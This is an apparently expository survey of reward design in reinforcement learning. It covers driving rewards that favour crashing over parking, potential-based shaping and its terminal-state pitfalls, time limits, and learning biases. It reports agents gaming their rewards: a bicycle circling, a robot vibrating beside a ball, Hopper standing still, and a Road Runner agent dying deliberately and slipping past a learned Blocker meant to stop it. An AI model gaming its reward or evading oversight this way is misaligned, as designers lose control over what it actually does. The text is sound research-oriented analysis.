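The rewards that researchers use to train driving policies combine the same ingredients as a contest score, which only ranks finished programs. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of them in detail, often by writing to their authors. They proposed eight checks for rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four has a problem, while failing any of the others is a warning.

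| Check | Sign of trouble | What the review found, or an example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping; in the 8 of these examined in detail, none separated it from the true reward |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two trips in the opposite order from people | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
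| Indifference point | The reward accepts more risk than people would | All 9 accepted more risk than a drunk teenage driver poses |
| Learnable loophole | A trained policy repeats a bad habit that the reward encourages | A racing car kept to the middle of the track at the expense of its racing line |
| Missing attribute | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | Passenger comfort |
| Redundant attribute | The reward counts one outcome twice | Separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
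| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the policy behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | A paper omits the reward, time limit, discount factor or time step | 9 of the 10 papers examined in detail |

To check preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that never moves with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. They could estimate both undiscounted returns for nine of the ten papers. The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 is an extreme case. It gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for maximum collision damage. A crash halfway along a 1 km route scores about 501 points, compared with 0 for staying parked.

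Two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, but this doesn't show how much risk they accept. To measure that, Knox and colleagues added a third trip, which ends in success, and calculated the break-even probability p for whole trips, which they call the indifference point:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. The returns are 0.8 for success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting out the 20-second limit, so p is 9.1/10.9, or 0.83. A policy that crashes in one crossing out of seven would earn more than a policy that never crosses.

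Knox and colleagues then converted p into kilometres per collision. A car at the indifference point completes p/(1 − p) successful trips for each crash. Assuming each crash happens halfway along the route, the car drives (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the route's length per collision. For the 20-metre crossing, this is 0.11 km. The most cautious of the nine rewards, from a study of driving through crowds, gave 1.02 km. By comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 in the United States has about one police-reported collision every 2,000 km.

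The comparison makes the rewards look somewhat worse than they are. Crossing a busy intersection is more dangerous than driving an average stretch of road, people don't report every minor collision to the police, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game. But these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

The time limit also affects the result. With a limit of 60 seconds, which the same researchers used for intersections with a blocked view, waiting costs 3 points instead of 1. If the other returns stay the same, p drops from 0.83 to 0.65, so the reward justifies far more risk even though the collision penalty is unchanged.

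### Why a realistic penalty can stop a beginner from driving

A larger penalty can discourage unsafe crossings, but the size required depends heavily on the policy's skill. Under the intersection reward, a policy that crosses safely with probability p gets a higher expected reward from crossing than from waiting only if the collision penalty is below 0.9 + 1.8p/(1 − p). That limit is 2.7 for a beginner that succeeds half the time, about 17 at a success rate of 90 percent, and about 179 at 99 percent. To demand 2,000 km between collisions, the designer would need a penalty of about 180,000, against a reward of 1 for reaching the other side, and no untrained policy would then have a reason to cross.

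Knox and colleagues accept that a large penalty can leave a policy stuck at not moving, but they object to treating a more lenient reward as the definition of good driving. They suggest keeping the true reward fixed and either starting from a policy that already drives fairly well or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. They leave it to future work to show that policies can learn under a reward that passes the checks.

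Later work confirms the danger. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that policies trained with only a collision penalty converged to near-zero speed, and that another reward, dominated by large safety penalties, produced overly conservative driving. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system whose reward consisted only of penalties for collisions and leaving the road. That system still learned to drive because its designers also trained it to imitate human driving, and because the simulated traffic replayed recorded journeys and would run into a stationary car.

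A speed reward can keep a car from moving, as a large collision penalty can. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, a CARLA driving policy whose reward adds up separate terms for speed, lane position and heading. The speed term compares the car's speed with a target, and at a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car collects the full speed reward. Lights in CARLA stay red for much longer than they stay green, and early in training the policy sometimes learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but a finished policy still slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light. These policies learned avoidance from their reward, unlike the parked cars of the Leaderboard.

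When Jaeger and colleagues averaged each update over 1,024 simulated steps instead of 256, the average driving score of the policy trained with Roach's reward fell from 34 to 2. On many routes the policy stayed parked, where it was rewarded for good position and heading. Larger batches make the updates smoother, and the researchers suspect that this makes it harder for a policy to escape a mediocre solution.

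Their replacement pays for little except progress. At each step,

r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − T.

The penalty factors lie between 0 and 1 and cover faults such as speeding or poor lane-keeping. A collision ends the episode and subtracts a penalty of T = 1, compared with 100 points for the whole route. The researchers kept T small so that a policy early in training would not lose reward by starting to drive. A stationary car earns nothing, and no loop can earn more than 100 points. With the larger batch, this reward raised the driving score from 21 to 38. With thirty times as much training data, a wider view of the road and other changes, the policy reached 64. Roach scored 22 under its original settings, and a rule-based planner scored 73.

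This reward fails Knox and colleagues' comparison of crashing and staying parked, because a crash halfway through the route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car earns 0. Yet the final policy hit other vehicles about 85 percent less often than Roach did. It could learn caution because a crash forfeits the reward for the rest of the route, which is worth far more than T early in a drive. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that policies similarly learned to drive safely with a collision penalty of zero, provided that all reward stopped after a collision. A reward can therefore teach a policy to avoid crashes and still be the wrong standard for deciding whether that policy is safe enough to use.

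The threat of losing future reward deters failure only when the car still has reward to lose. Jaeger and colleagues found this in nuPlan, a simulator in which every episode lasts 15 seconds even if the car has already completed its route. Their policies drove aggressively for short-term progress and took less care to avoid collisions, so the researchers gave 60 of the 100 points for staying in the episode and 40 for progress. Rewarding a car for staying in the episode would normally encourage it to park, but nuPlan episodes start with the car already moving at the speed of the recorded human driver. In CARLA, where cars start from rest, the researchers had found that giving separate credit for comfort and safe distances led to worse driving, because a parked car earns that credit too.

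### When crashing costs less than waiting

A collision penalty can also be too small compared with the penalty for waiting. One reward that Knox and colleagues examined subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, which ends the episode. If an obstacle blocks the road for more than ten seconds, hitting it loses fewer points than waiting. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) describe the same failure in *Balancing Progress and Safety*. They argue that adjusting the weights may reduce the problem but doesn't remove its cause, which is that the reward penalizes the collision but not the risky driving that leads up to it.

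Their own reward adds a penalty that grows as the car gets dangerously close to other vehicles or obstacles. The penalty for a collision is between 0.5 and 1 before weighting, depending on speed, so braking reduces it even when the car can no longer avoid the crash. There is no penalty for running out of time, because a car may have to wait for a gap in traffic. They also avoided giving progress the lowest weight, because that could produce a policy that never moves. In simulated intersections without traffic lights, this reward reduced collisions by 21 percent on average compared with the baseline rewards and increased progress.

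Two rewards weigh progress against collisions more directly. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) gives a reward equal to the rate of progress if there is no collision and −1 if there is one. It includes progress because a planner can avoid collisions by creeping along. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores stretches of 3.2 seconds. A collision or a serious departure from the road makes the whole stretch worth −5 and removes any credit for what might have followed. Otherwise, the reward is the car's progress multiplied by quality factors that never fall to zero, so poor driving reduces the reward for progress but never eliminates it.

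These designs differ widely in how much risk they make worthwhile. The table shows the earlier test applied to four of them, using their published formulas without discounting. In each case, a car has cleanly completed 90 percent of a route and must either give up for good or attempt the rest, with some chance of hitting a pedestrian. The calculation for *CorrectionPlanner* assumes that full progress is worth 1.

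| Score or reward | Gives up | Finishes cleanly | Hits the pedestrian | Attempt pays if the collision chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CorrectionPlanner* | 0.9 | 1 | −1 | 5% |
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 and 2.1 | 90 | 100 | 50 | 20% |
| Normalized driving score, 10 km route, harsher coefficients | 90 | 100 | 79 | 49% |
| Jaeger and colleagues | 90 | 100 | 89 | 91% |

Even the strictest of these thresholds would be unacceptable on a real road, where a driver facing a 5 percent chance of hitting someone would brake and wait. Whether a trained policy does the same depends on how much reward it loses by waiting and whether it learned during training that the road eventually clears.

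## Adding progress rewards without changing the best policy

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and earned reward on each circle. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a similar case in which designers rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate.

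The driving researchers in the previous section mostly dealt with bad incentives by adjusting the sizes of rewards and penalties. A more general remedy for circling is to subtract for every retreat exactly the bonus given for the advance. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate this with a row of four places leading to a goal worth 100 points. The agent loses 1 point for each step along the row. If the designer adds 3 points for every step forward, the agent gains 2 − 1 = 1 point from a step forward and a step back, and it can repeat the pair forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every step back, the agent loses 2 points from the pair, the same as without the bonus.

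### How the progress rewards cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which says how far the task has progressed. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

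where γ is the discount factor. An episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃ collects three of these shaping rewards. After discounting, they are:

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive term in each line cancels the negative term in the next, so the total is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps it is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). For example, with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the two shaping rewards are 0.36 and 0.32. Discounting reduces the second to 0.288, so the total is 0.648, or 0.9² × 0.8.

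If the task never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Skalse and colleagues proved that this is one of the two cases in which nobody can hack a proxy reward. The same holds from any later state. For a robot at the edge of a gap, shaping lowers the expected return of jumping and of waiting by the same Φ(s), so the break-even probability doesn't change.

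The agent also gains no shaping reward by going in loops. A loop of L steps that returns to s earns (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which is zero without discounting and slightly positive with discounting and a negative potential. But the loop also delays everything that follows, including the remaining shaping rewards, whose total value falls from −Φ(s) to −γᴸΦ(s). The two amounts add up to −Φ(s), exactly what the agent would have received without the loop.

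In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a 9 × 9 grid through the single opening in a row of wall or lava. Each agent could see only a few squares around itself. In one condition, the agents were rewarded for every increase in potential but not penalized for decreases, so they could collect reward by moving back and forth between two squares. Each cycle takes six actions, including the turns, and with γ = 0.99 repeating it forever is worth about 2.0, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task. Most agents did learn it when the bonus used the same measure of distance in potential-based form.

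*Good Robot!* (2019) uses a rule partway between these two. Hundt, Killeen and colleagues trained a robot arm on tasks such as stacking blocks, and set the progress reward to zero whenever an action undid earlier work. An arm that knocks over its stack earns nothing for that action but keeps the reward it earned by building, so L in the break-even formula stays at zero. The rule therefore deters a risky move only if a safer action would also earn something. A potential would instead subtract the reward for the whole lost stack.

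### In what sense the condition is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. For every bonus that is not potential-based, there is some task in which it can lead to a worse policy. The designer's own task may not be one of these, but ruling that out requires further assumptions about the task. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the best policy, but it doesn't give the agent any guidance.

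Suppose a robot earns 0.3 the first time it reaches the edge of the gap and keeps the credit even if it falls. If every route to the door crosses the gap, this bonus is harmless, because the robot collects it on any delivery. But suppose the building also has a longer corridor with no gap, which the robot can always complete, and the robot clears the gap nine times in ten. The designer wants the robot to take the corridor, but the route across the gap now earns 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 on average, against 1 for the corridor. Deciding whether the bonus is safe requires knowing the floor plan, so a designer writing a reward for many buildings needs the potential-based form.

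### The exception for episodes that end

In the proof, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, but most training episodes end after a limited number of steps, so some of it remains. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this remaining term can change the best policy, because the agent's actions determine which state it ends in. In his example, an agent chooses between an ending with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and an ending with no reward and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

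Klassen's row of places doesn't have this problem, even though its goal has a potential of 9, because every episode ends at that goal. The robot's one-time reward of 0.3 has the problem because it is never subtracted later. It is equivalent to a potential that rises to 0.3 at the edge and is still 0.3 when the episode ends.

Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step. This does not solve the problem, because the states just before the two endings can differ in potential by the same amount. Setting the potential of the last state to zero does solve it. The final shaping reward is then −Φ(s), where s is the state before the last one, and this removes whatever progress credit the agent still holds. A state needs a potential of zero only in episodes that end there, and can keep its usual potential in the others.

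This example shows how the leftover term affects a hazardous step. An agent starts at potential 0 and has reached a state with potential 0.8. It can stop there, which ends the episode, or try a step that reaches the goal with probability p. The goal has a reward of 1 and a potential of 1. If the step fails, the episode ends in a state with potential 0. There is no discounting.

| Outcome | Original task | Shaped, potential kept at the end | Shaped, potential set to zero at the end |
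|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Tries and reaches the goal | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tries and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trying is better if | p > 0 | p > 0.4 | p > 0 |

In the original task, trying is never worse for the agent than stopping. If the agent keeps the potential when the episode ends, trying earns 2p on average, where p is its chance of success, and stopping earns 0.8, so the agent does better to stop when p is below 0.4. If the terminal potential is zero, the agent loses the 0.8 when it stops, so trying is again never worse than stopping.

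Smaller potentials weaken the incentive to stop but don't remove it. If the designer divides all the potentials by ten, the agent stops only when p is below 0.08/1.1, or about 0.07. That may be enough for a policy that often succeeds, but one that clears the gap once in 500 jumps would still stop. Keeping the potential is also harmless at this step if failure leaves the agent at 0.8, because it then loses no credit. The problem arises when the potential measures the agent's current position and a fall sends the agent back to the start.

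Researchers disagree about what the potential should be when a time limit stops an episode. Grześ requires it to be zero wherever an episode stops, and Müller and Kudenko (2025) agree in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the usual potential at the time limit because the task had not ended. After 324 steps with γ = 0.99, the discounted potential left over was at most 4 percent of the largest potential, so it hardly mattered in their case. After 20 steps, it could be as much as 82 percent. If the limit is short and the training program treats it as the end of the task, an agent can wait beside the gap until time runs out and keep most of its progress reward.

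### What the repair costs

When the terminal potential is zero, the agent loses its partial credit after every failure, however close it came to the goal. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* that if only the goal carries a reward, all episodes that miss it have the same return with this shaping. A robot that reaches the edge of the gap gets the same score as one that wanders off in the wrong direction. If GRPO scores whole attempts without discounting, shaping would therefore make a group of failed attempts no more informative, even though such groups are a main reason for adding partial credit.

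Algorithms that score each step separately can still use the shaping rewards, at least for a while. Many of them train a *critic*, a second network that predicts the return from each state, and favour actions that turn out better than predicted. Early in training, the critic's predictions don't account for the later loss that offsets the shaping reward, so a step towards the goal turns out better than predicted. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the critic's prediction falls by exactly Φ(s) in each state, the shaping terms cancel at every step and the policy gets the same updates as without shaping.

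Their experiments show that this temporary guidance can help. On the grid with a row of lava, agents without shaping soon learned not to die but often ran out of time, and 88 percent of those timeouts ended on the near side of the lava. The researchers concluded that the agents could not find the opening, although their behavior could look like avoidance. A potential based on the shortest path around the lava, with a terminal value of zero, raised the average final success rate from 76 to 93 percent for agents with a 7 × 7 view, and from 71 to 89 percent for agents with a 5 × 5 view. A potential based on straight-line distance, which can lead the agent up to the lava and away from the opening, gave no clear benefit. How much shaping helps therefore depends heavily on the potential, even though the guarantee holds for any potential.

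Cipollone and colleagues kept the terminal potential and corrected the policy another way. They first solve a simplified version of the task, such as a map of rooms instead of exact positions, and use its values as the potential. One learner trains on the shaped rewards and chooses the actions. A second learner trains on the same experience with only the original rewards and supplies the final policy. They proved that the second learner converges to the best policy for the original task if the learning algorithm can learn from another policy's actions and the first learner keeps trying every action occasionally. The second condition could be slow to satisfy at a gap, because if the first learner learns to stop there, the second gets data on jumping only when the first jumps at random.

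Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) faced the same dilemma in *ELLA*, a method that rewards an agent for completing simple instructions that lead up to a more complex one. They subtract the shaping rewards at the end of a successful episode but not an unsuccessful one, because otherwise the shaping would no longer distinguish failures that came close from those that made little progress. One method for training language-model agents on long tasks also deliberately keeps its terminal potential.

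With a rule like ELLA's, the designer has to keep the credit small. Suppose the agent keeps a credit of b after a failed episode, and a successful episode is worth 1 after the deduction. If b is below 1, an agent that already has the credit and would keep it after failing gains by trying, however small its chance of success. But an agent that must choose between a guaranteed b and a different route, which succeeds with probability p and earns nothing if it fails, will take the credit whenever b is larger than p. This rarely matters when b is 0.05, but when b is 0.5 the agent would turn down a route that works 40 percent of the time.

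### What an untrained agent notices first

The guarantee applies to complete episodes, but an agent early in training responds mostly to the reward for the next step. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, as is common in navigation, it is negative everywhere and jumps to zero when the episode ends. Entering any terminal state, including one that kills the agent, then earns a positive shaping reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that halfway to the goal, under the straight-line potential, a step into lava earns about 0.5 and the best step towards the goal about 0.12. Over the whole episode, the agent gains nothing by dying, because the total shaping reward is the same whether the episode ends in lava or at the goal, and only reaching the goal earns the task reward.

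Untrained agents walked into the lava anyway. The table shows how often training episodes ended there in the first 500,000 steps.

| Shaping | View of 7 × 7 squares | View of 5 × 5 squares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Straight-line potential | 53.3% | 58.2% |

In a simulator these deaths only waste computing time, but they would matter to a designer training a physical robot. Lowering the potential of the squares next to the lava left the learning speed about the same, and slightly more agents died early on (56.3 percent with the wider view). A potential can't penalize the step into the lava, because its value at terminal states has to be zero. The opening lies in the same row as the lava, so a lower potential there may also discourage the agent from taking the only way through.

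A positive potential creates the opposite bias. The agent loses its accumulated credit on the final step, so at first ending the episode looks bad, even at the goal. In the example with potential 0.8, the step into the goal earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. With a potential of 1.5, it would earn −0.5. Müller and Kudenko derive from this that the potential should lie between 0 and 1 in all non-terminal states when the goal gives 1, every other step gives 0 and the agent's initial estimates are zero. Outside that range the best policy is still the same, but the agent's first experiences are misleading. If the potential is above 1, the agent learns from its first visit to the goal to stay away. If it is below 0, ending the episode anywhere looks good, as it did with the lava.

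Discounting creates a smaller problem of the same kind. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.8, an agent that stands still receives a shaping reward of −0.008 at every step, and an agent that raises its potential by less than about 0.0081 in one step also receives a negative shaping reward. A robot that edges carefully towards the gap may therefore receive less reward at each step than the designer intended. With negative potentials, small retreats earn a positive reward. Müller and Kudenko show that no continuous potential avoids both errors.

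### Shifting the potential

A designer can add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state without changing the best policy. Müller and Kudenko studied how to choose this constant for Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the return, called a Q-value, for each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that shaping a Q-learner has the same effect as adding the potential to its initial Q-values. Potential-based shaping therefore acts as a first guess at the Q-values. It can save the agent a lot of exploration, and if the guess is wrong, the agent will correct it with enough experience.

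How well a potential works depends on the agent's initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent on a 25 × 25 grid the best conceivable potential, the true value of each state under the best policy. Every correct action then has a shaped reward of exactly zero, and every mistake has a negative one. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent still had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. Starting at 1 made every untried action look better than the correct ones, while starting at −1 made the agent keep repeating whichever actions it happened to try early. Starting at 0 worked quickly, and starting at 0.01 worked better still.

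Their remedy is to shift the potential so that, early in training, only progress raises the agent's value estimates. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the Q-values start at zero. The first time the agent steps towards the goal, its estimate for that action falls unless the shaping reward exceeds 1. Adding 1 to every non-terminal reward corrects this, which with γ = 0.99 means lowering the potential of every non-terminal state by 100. But the terminal potential has to stay at zero, so the last step of every episode now earns an extra 100 points, whether it leads through the door or to the bottom of the gap. Müller and Kudenko warn that, depending on the sign of the shift, their method may make an agent focus on ending episodes anywhere or on never ending them. They consider it less suitable when episodes are short or when it matters which terminal state the agent reaches. The terminal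 state usually does matter in a task with a hazardous step.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a shift in the opposite direction with a policy-gradient method. On the grid with a wall instead of lava, and with the narrower view, 3 of 10 agents trained with the shortest-path potential never learned the task and looped until time ran out, while all 10 agents without shaping learned it. One possible reason is that timing out earned more undiscounted reward than reaching the goal. The negative potential gives a small positive reward at every step, so in the failed runs an episode that timed out collected 2.5 to 2.8 points, while one that reached the goal collected only about 2.1. Adding 1 to the potential turned that small reward into a small penalty. It also put a shaping reward of about −0.92 on the final step of a 12-step route, nearly cancelling the reward for the goal. With this change, 2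 of 10 agents still never learned the task. The researchers don't know why, though they suspect either the critic, which has to predict a potential that depends on parts of the map the agent can't see, or the program that rescales rewards during training. Ten runs is a small sample, but the result is a reason to run an unshaped baseline before relying on the theorem.

### Potentials that are learned or change during training

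The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which nobody knows in advance. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) instead use the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant η, and update it during training. They proved that the method converges without changing which action is best when η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. In their tests on 40 Atari video games, an η near 2 worked best overall, far above the proof's limit for such a discount factor. In aggregate, the method learned faster than the unshaped baseline. Its results on individual games are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best of six values of η for each game.

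Hazardous steps call for further caution, because a potential built from the agent's own estimates can't encourage an agent that has never cleared the gap to cross it. Such an agent assigns no special value to the far side, and the potential only spreads information about rewards the agent has already found.

A potential may also change within an episode. Adamczyk and colleagues cite a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the best policy stays the same even if the potential never converges. For the terms to cancel, the program must later subtract the same number that it added when the agent reached a state. Suppose the agent receives 0.8 on reaching the edge of the gap, and the designer's program then lowers the potential of that state to 0.5. The next shaping reward should still subtract 0.8. If it subtracts 0.5 instead, the agent keeps 0.3, and it can collect this difference repeatedly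 if such revisions happen regularly.

Stored experience raises a similar question, because many algorithms reuse past steps long after the potential has changed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of twelve families of methods, lists stored experience, learned critics and reward rescaling among the parts of modern training systems that can affect the guarantee. According to the review, it is still unresolved how fast a potential can change before learning becomes unstable.

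## Choosing how episodes end, and getting hard steps learned at all

In potential-based shaping, a term left over at the end of an episode can change which policy is best. A fixed reward for every step can do the same, but only if the agent can end the episode. Designers often add such a reward, either as a bonus for staying upright or as a penalty for taking time.

### Bonuses and charges for each step

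Suppose an agent receives an extra amount c at every step. In a task that never ends, this adds c / (1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In an episode of T steps, it adds c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ), or cT without discounting, so a positive c favours policies that keep the episode going and a negative c favours policies that end it early.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for a delivery 20 steps away, with a limit of 200 steps and no discounting. With a bonus of 0.01 per step, delivering is worth 1.2 and standing still until the limit is worth 2. Any bonus above 1/180, or about 0.006, makes standing still the better choice. A penalty of 0.01 per step removes that incentive but can make it better to end the episode early by failing. If the gap is too wide to jump and the safe way round takes 150 steps, delivering is worth −0.5, while walking into the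 gap after 10 steps is worth −0.1.

The designer can make the constant neutral again by adding γc/(1 − γ) to the last reward, which is the discounted total of the constant rewards the agent would have received by continuing forever. With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, this correction is 0.99, almost as much as the reward for the delivery.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) saw an agent linger this way in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. Without discounting and without information about the remaining time, the robot learned to actively stay in place and collect the bonus.

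### When the reward can only be positive, or only negative

The same bias can enter through a learned reward. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called the *discriminator* learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent gets a higher reward for actions that look like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimated probability that an action came from the expert, one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Another is log D, which is never positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the first acts as a bonus for surviving and the second as a penalty for every step.

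Their example has a start, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle to the goal. A second policy goes to the middle, goes back to the start, and then follows the expert's route. A fully trained discriminator comparing the two gives a reward of about 0.30 for the first move, 0.48 for the last and roughly 0 for going back. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a discounted return of about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06. For the expert's route to have the higher return, the reward for the first move would have to be less than 0.01.

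When Kostrikov and colleagues fixed an untrained discriminator's output at 0.5, Hopper received the same positive reward at each step. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, and did better than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Because the reward's sign alone can produce this result, a good score with a learned reward is weak evidence that the reward has captured what the expert was doing. The always-positive reward failed completely on tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations.

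Most imitation methods treat the end of an episode as an *absorbing state*, which the agent never leaves and where it earns zero reward. Kostrikov and colleagues instead let the discriminator learn a reward for that state. If the expert's episodes end at the goal, ending there earns reward, and the agent no longer gains by delaying the end of the episode. They also tried adding the absorbing state's whole future value to the last reward, as in the correction above, but found that this made training much less stable.

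Even with a reward that can take either sign, agents commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises their clumsy actions, so most rewards are negative.

### Dying to replay the easy level

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that collects seed while a coyote chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a "Score Exploit" that trained agents often find. The agent lets the coyote kill it at a precise moment, which sends it back to repeat part of Level 1. It scores more there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master, and the extra points outweigh the loss of a life.

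Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent every death on Level 1. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched the agent, replaced each fatal action with a safe one and penalized the agent. A neural network, the *Blocker*, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over. Deaths stayed rare until about 16 million frames into training, when the agent found a new version of the exploit: running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting for the coyote. The researchers presume the Blocker failed because this position looked unlike the others.

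They then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight. But the game still gave more points for replaying Level 1, so any death the Blocker failed to recognise still raised the agent's score, and the agent tended to find such deaths during training. Giving no points for repeated sections would have removed the incentive, but it would also have changed the game.

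### What a time limit teaches

A time limit can be part of the task, as when a parcel must arrive by noon, or a convenience that lets the trainer restart the simulator often. Pardo and colleagues argue that these two kinds of limit need different treatment.

If the time limit is real, the agent needs the remaining time as an input, because the best action can depend on it. In one of their tests, a car sits in a queue nine places from an exit and earns a reward only for reaching it. Staying in the queue moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80 percent of the time but causes a collision 10 percent of the time, which ends the episode. With unlimited time and no discounting, a car that stays in the queue always arrives, while one that overtakes at every place arrives only about 35 percent of the time, or (8/9)⁹. With one place and one step left, overtaking succeeds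 80 percent of the time and waiting 50 percent. Agents given the remaining time learned to adjust their risk to it. The others settled on poor mixtures of the two actions that varied with the random seed.

A designer who shortens a real time limit is therefore also making risky actions more worthwhile.

If the time limit is only a convenience, the trainer should value the last state as if the task continued. Pardo and colleagues do this by adding the critic's prediction of what the agent would have earned by continuing, which is called *bootstrapping*. They tested it on a grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, a penalty of 1 per move, and episodes of only three steps. The agent always headed for the nearest goal when the trainer treated running out of time as a real ending, but it learned to head for the more valuable one with bootstrapping. Hopper trained this way on episodes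 of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

Whether a shaping potential should be zero at a time limit also depends on bootstrapping. With bootstrapping, the critic's prediction from the final state already has that state's potential subtracted. This cancels the potential added by the shaping reward, so the trainer can keep the usual potential. Without bootstrapping, the added potential is not canceled, so it should be set to zero.

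### Why a step that pays may never be learned

Even when the reward is right, a policy can fail to learn the hard step because of mistakes it makes during training. A standard example comes from the section on *Q-learning* in Sutton and Barto's textbook. An agent crosses a grid from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff along the edge between them. The reward is −1 for each step and −100 for falling, which also returns the agent to the start. The agent takes its preferred action 90 percent of the time and a random one otherwise.

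Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will always choose the best next action. It learns the shortest route, right along the cliff edge, and sometimes falls off because of its random moves. Sarsa, a related method, updates its estimates using the actions the agent actually takes, including random ones. With four directions to choose from, the agent has a 2.5 percent chance of stepping off at each point beside the cliff, an expected loss of at least 2.5 points per step. Walking one row further away adds only two steps to the trip. Sarsa therefore learns a longer, safer path and earns more than Q-learning during training.

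Like Sarsa, policy-gradient methods score the attempts that the current policy makes. Suppose a jump needs ten exact actions and any random action ruins it. A policy that acts randomly 10 percent of the time makes the jump in 35 percent of attempts, and one that acts randomly 1 percent of the time makes it in 90 percent. If the break-even probability is 40 percent, the first policy learns to avoid the jump and the second learns to make it. Sutton and Barto note that both of their methods would end up on the shortest path if the randomness were reduced gradually. For the jump, reducing it gradually works only if the policy is still jumping by the time its actions become reliable.

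A learner that repeats what has worked becomes biased against risky and unfamiliar options, because it stops collecting the evidence that could correct a bad first impression. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too.

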